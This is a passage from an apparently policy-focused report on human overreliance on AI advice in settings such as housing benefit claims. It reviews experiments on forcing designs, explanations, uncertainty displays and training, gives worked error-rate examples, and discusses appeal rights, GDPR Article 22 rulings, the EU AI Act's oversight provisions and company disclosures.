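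In *To Trust or to Think*, the best-known early test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some designs made participants answer before they saw the advice, and others made them wait or ask for it. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they got the advice and an explanation immediately, though they still followed some of it. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped more when participants enjoyed hard thinking, though those participants may have needed the least help.

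Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In Everett's trial, AI helped doctors whether or not they answered before seeing the AI's answer.

Answering first might also make people stubborn. The doctors in Chanda's dermatology study answered first and often rejected good advice, but nobody saw the advice first, so the study can't show whether the order contributed. Answering first also takes time. If it adds three minutes to each of 200 housing claims, an officer spends ten more hours on them. An office could reduce this by asking for first answers only on claims where a mistake could make someone lose their home.

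### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Explanations help when they make errors quicker to find. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If the housing model counts one job twice, showing the two matching payslip entries side by side lets the officer see the mistake in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the claimant's income is too high gives the officer more to read and may make the wrong answer more convincing.

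Showing people less of the AI's work does not necessarily make them more careful. In another experiment that the paper cites, people relied on wrong answers least when they saw the AI's complete solution, more when they saw part of it, and most when they saw no explanation. People also checked and steered an AI's data analysis better when the system broke the analysis into steps and assumptions they could edit.

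AI systems can also include a statement of uncertainty in their answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, like the one in the title, participants agreed with them less and gave more accurate answers themselves. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence brought people's estimates of its accuracy closer to its actual accuracy.

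Doctors who saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case gained 7.6 percentage points, the clearest recent benefit for professionals, though that trial used planted errors. A hospital would have to run three more language models on every case to provide the same aids.

A confidence figure can be accurate without helping people decide what to check. If the housing model is right on 90 per cent of claims and displays "90 per cent" beside every one, the figure is correct, but the officer can't use it to choose which claims to check. She needs a figure that falls when the model is likely to be wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers still struggle to compute one reliably for language models. Training can make this worse because human raters often prefer answers that sound confident, so a developer who trains a model on their ratings may teach it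 to sound sure when it shouldn't.

### Training

A 20-hour course did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from wrong advice, and the trial could not show how much it helped.

Letting people experience a system's failures may work better than telling them it can fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, although they still did not check everything they should have. The experiment was small and did not involve chatbots, but an employer could easily copy the method by including known errors in a practice session and showing staff which ones they missed.

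Knowing more about AI does not guarantee better judgment. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2026), participants worked on logic problems from the law school admission test and could use ChatGPT. They did better than people normally do without AI, but they overestimated their scores, and those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. This correlation does not show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident, but it is a good reason to judge AI courses by the mistakes people make afterwards rather than by how much they know or how confident they feel.

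### A safeguard that catches more errors and worsens decisions

Suppose the housing office has a newer model that is right on 180 of 200 old claims and wrong on 20. Officers accept or reject each recommendation, and rejecting a wrong one always leads to the right decision. The office then tries a new safeguard, a warning that tells officers to look for mistakes:

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
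|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that officers catch | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers accept | 12 | 7 |
| Right recommendations that officers reject | 4 of 180 | 14 of 180 |
| Total wrong decisions | 16 | 21 |

With the warning, officers made five more mistakes overall. They caught 13 of the AI's errors, up from 8, but they also rejected ten more correct recommendations. They made 21 errors in total, while the model alone would have made 20. A manager who counted only the caught errors would wrongly call the warning a success.

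The warning could still be worth keeping if some mistakes matter more than others. It prevents five mistakes from accepting bad advice and causes ten from rejecting good advice, so it does more good than harm if wrongly accepting advice is more than twice as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Suppose each of the 200 recommendations was to stop a family's benefit. The warning would let five families keep a benefit they were entitled to, and ten families keep one they were not. Many people would accept that trade, but the office should make the choice openly and in advance.

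The result also depends on how often the model is wrong. The warning raised the share of wrong recommendations that officers caught by 25 percentage points, and the share of right ones they rejected by about 5.6 points. If these effects stayed the same, this is what would happen on 200 claims with models of different accuracy:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Mistakes prevented | Mistakes added | Net effect on wrong decisions |
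|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 6 | 19 fewer |
| 18% | 9 | 9 | No change |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 5 more |
| 2% | 1 | 11 | 10 more |

Many laboratory experiments use advice that is wrong about half the time, so a warning that works well in an experiment could do harm in an office where the model is usually right. Its effects would probably also change, since staff who rarely see an error may start ignoring the warning. The office therefore has to test the safeguard at the error rate its staff will face.

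If two groups of officers each judged 200 claims, the difference between 16 and 21 errors could easily be due to chance. To detect a difference of that size reliably, the office would need roughly 2,100 claims in each group, and more if some officers are much better than others. A small office could pool its results with those of other offices that use the same model.

The test should assign officers or claims to the safeguard at random, record how long each decision takes, and run long enough for the novelty to wear off. Researchers normally ask for a first answer to calculate the correction and retention rates, but asking for one is itself a safeguard. An office that asks everyone for a first answer will be comparing two safeguards, so it should skip this step for at least one group and compare only the final decisions.

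### Practice without AI

The evidence that regular unaided practice works is mostly indirect, and some of it comes from airlines. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

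An office that wants its staff to keep their judgment should have them practise whole decisions. An officer whose only practice is adding up payslips by hand once a month will stay good at addition, but may forget how to recognise when a payslip needs a closer look.

Working without AI some of the time may not be enough to preserve skills. Doctors at the Polish clinics still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI. If the AI caused the fall in their detection rate, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The doctors may have lacked feedback, since a doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't find out.

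Old claims with known outcomes solve this problem, because officers can learn at once whether they were right. Mistakes on them also harm no one. The housing officer who was right on 75 per cent of claims alone and 86 per cent with the original model would make about two extra mistakes if she decided 20 live claims without it. Practising on 20 old claims instead would take her a little over three hours, at ten minutes each. An agency with many branches could test whether this practice is worth the time by introducing it monthly at half of them, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups' unaided scores a year later.

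Learners need a different arrangement because they have no skill to preserve yet. An employer could set up its assistant to give trainees only hints, as the less harmful chatbot in the Turkish experiment did, and full answers once they have passed a test without the assistant.

### Rights to refuse, to get reasons and to appeal

A right to refuse AI is worth little if refusing means worse service. If claimants who choose a human officer wait six weeks and everyone else waits a day, people with rent to pay will choose the software. An office can test the right by comparing waiting times and outcomes for similar claims handled by officers and by the software. Keeping a proper human alternative costs money, but it gives some officers regular work without the software, which may help them keep their skills.

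Appeals can correct many decisions, but few people use them. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reported in 2025 that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of these denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the appealed denials. The figures cover all such denials, whether or not AI played a part. They suggest that appealing is well worth it for people with a good case, but don't show how many of the roughly 2.8 million denials that nobody appealed were wrong.

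An organisation can estimate what share of its wrong decisions are corrected on appeal by reopening a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose a housing office refuses 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 30 of them rightly win. The office then reopens 100 of the other 950 refusals and finds that eight were wrong, which suggests about 76 wrong refusals that nobody appealed. Appeals have therefore corrected 30 of roughly 106 wrong refusals, or 28 per cent. If the sample contains several mistakes of the same kind, the office should check every claim for that mistake. The Australian government failed to do this when tribunals rejected Robodebt's income averaging.

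People also need to know the reasons for a decision, because they can't challenge one they don't understand. The main protection in the EU is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

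The word "solely" seems to leave a large gap, because an organisation can have an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it merely supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

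The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had no one to ask for an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency could say it had made no decision. Under the ruling, how the lender uses the score matters more than who formally makes the decision. A deployer whose staff nearly always follow a score therefore can't safely assume that Article 22 does not apply, although the court did not say how often staff would have to follow it for the article to apply.

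In February 2025 the same court ruled on an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh that claim against her right to know. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so deployers should check the current text.

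### Does human oversight legitimise flawed systems?

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that they have two faults. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and seldom improve on the algorithm. Second, the policies promise oversight that doesn't work, which makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they should have rejected. Governments can reassure the public that a person makes the decisions, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

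A 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the claim that people are poor overseers of AI. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice, and they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works. He wants the public to be able to review that case before an agency adopts the system. He does not conclude that governments should remove the human and keep the algorithm.

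One reply is that people in the process do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that people can also keep a service running when the software fails, slow down a process that shouldn't be rushed, and treat the affected person with respect. A claimant may reasonably want to explain her circumstances to someone who can understand them, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a reason to keep the officer, but it doesn't answer the charge that she makes a bad system look acceptable, and her sympathy could even make an unfair refusal easier to accept.

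Another reply is that oversight often fails because organisations set it up badly. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the case, control over her own behaviour, and the right intentions. An officer with a doubled caseload and slow access to payslips lacks at least some of these. Laux (2024) assumes in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and proposes rules to guard against this, such as requiring them to justify their decisions and letting others review those decisions.

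These replies show that oversight can be improved, but an agency still has to show that it has improved its own. In the test of the warning, the model alone made 20 errors. Housing officers reduced that to 16 without the warning, but with it the total rose to 21. If the office had kept the warning without counting total errors, it would have kept telling claimants that a person had checked their case, even though the checking made the decisions slightly worse than the model's alone.

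### Articles 4 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, addresses overreliance in two places. Article 4, which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. It originally required providers (the companies that supply AI systems) and deployers to do their best to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of it.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Under the new text, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. They must take account of their staff's experience and the people on whom they will use the system. A benefits office could probably comply by running a suitable course, without checking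 whether its officers made fewer mistakes afterwards.

Article 14 is more demanding but covers only high-risk systems, which include many of those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
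- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An office that gave its officers no time to open payslips would have trouble meeting that requirement. But awareness of automation bias may be a weak protection, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

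The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as benefits, hiring and education now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission may limit some of the requirements, including human oversight, for products whose safety laws already give equal or better protection.

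Europe's standards bodies contributed to the delay by missing their deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies show they comply. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. A deployer that wants to know now whether its oversight works will have to test it without waiting for the remaining standards.

### Who should act?

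The Delphi panel also rated how responsible each group is for addressing each risk. For most risks, Saeri and colleagues report median ratings of 4 to 5 out of 5 for governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) and for developers of general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. Affected people mostly got 2 to 3, and users got a moderate rating at most.

Some panelists assigned responsibility for overreliance and loss of agency differently. One argued that the firms that buy AI models "can and will ignore even effective mitigations", and are responsible when they do. Another held the user primarily responsible for loss of agency, because it depends on how carefully people think when they delegate. A third raised the rating for general-purpose developers to the maximum, because their design choices come before everyone else's.

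Part of the disagreement arises because a single rating had to cover who should act, who has the skills and resources to act, and who contributes to the harm, and these can be different parties. A developer can train a model to express doubt, but only the housing office can give its officers time to read payslips, and only a legislature can give every claimant a right of appeal. The user, in this case the housing officer, has the least control because she can read more carefully but usually can't change her caseload.

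The emphasis on general-purpose developers also fits some cases badly, such as Robodebt, which involved no such developer. For a system like that, most of the responsibility belongs to the deployer and to the courts and regulators that can stop it. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many groups share responsibility, each may leave the problem to the others. Making one named person in the deploying organisation accountable for each safeguard would reduce that danger.

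The panel expected "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures to lower the severity of each of the 24 risks by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. But the researchers did not ask which measures would achieve this, so an organisation can't use the survey to choose between, for example, an appeals office and a training course.

### What governments and companies have written down

US federal documents on AI seldom deal with either risk in detail. Hung and colleagues (September 2026) examined 684 of them, dating from January 2020 to January 2026, and counted how many mentioned each risk and how many set out specific measures against it:

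| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 (12%) | 24 (4%) |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 (9%) | 16 (2%) |
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 (11%) |

The count includes proposals that never became law, so it overstates how much these documents protect people. It also leaves out general laws, such as those that let people challenge a government decision in court, which may protect a benefit claimant better than any document about AI. The count does show that federal authorities have paid far more attention to attacks on AI systems than to overreliance on them.

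Large companies mention the two risks even less. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the 100 largest, 6 per cent acknowledged overreliance and 4 per cent acknowledged loss of agency, compared with 41 per cent for discrimination. For the 1,000 largest, the study estimates 1.5 per cent for overreliance and 0.4 per cent for loss of agency. All the top-100 companies that acknowledged loss of agency were in the information sector, so none of the 21 banks, insurers and other financial firms did.

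Company reports may not show how risks are managed, because a company may manage a risk without writing about it or write about it and do nothing. The researchers found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported taking some action on AI risks, but the reports rarely had enough detail to link an action to a particular risk. They recommend asking companies to name the risks they face and the measures that address each one.

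Compulsory reporting can change behaviour. The same study cites research on British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after the government made them publish the figures. Emissions are much easier to count than lost appeals, though. A hospital or insurer that had to report on overreliance might only describe its training course. Requiring it to publish the results of planted-error tests, and the share of unappealed decisions that turn out to be wrong, would give outsiders figures to compare.

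AI developers have gone further in their published principles. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, within limits the company sets, and normally to treat a person's instructions as the best guide to that. This helps users keep control of a task, but it could conflict with preserving their skills. If a pupil tells a chatbot to write her essay, the model would have to judge whether following that clear instruction serves her.

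Anthropic addresses dependence in the constitution it published in January 2026 for its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid encouraging people to rely on it when this is not in their real interest, and considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should help her learn if she has said she wants to improve. Anthropic also wants Claude to give emotional support to people who seek it while encouraging other sources of support in their lives. The constitution gives high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, but this concerns people's ability to correct the model and would not give a claimant a way to contest a decision.

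Published principles describe how models are meant to behave, but outsiders need evidence of how they do behave. Sharma's analysis of Claude conversations, which dates from a month before Anthropic published the constitution, is a suitable baseline. Repeating it with the same methods would show whether conversations with disempowering potential have become rarer, although newer models and different users could also have changed the rate. An independent group should be able to check the result, because a company that earns more when people use its chatbot more has a reason to interpret dependence as satisfaction.

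Neither company's principles give rights to people who never use its models. If the housing office relies on a language model to summarise files, the claimant doesn't instruct the model and can't tell it that she wants to decide for herself, so her protection depends on the office and the law.
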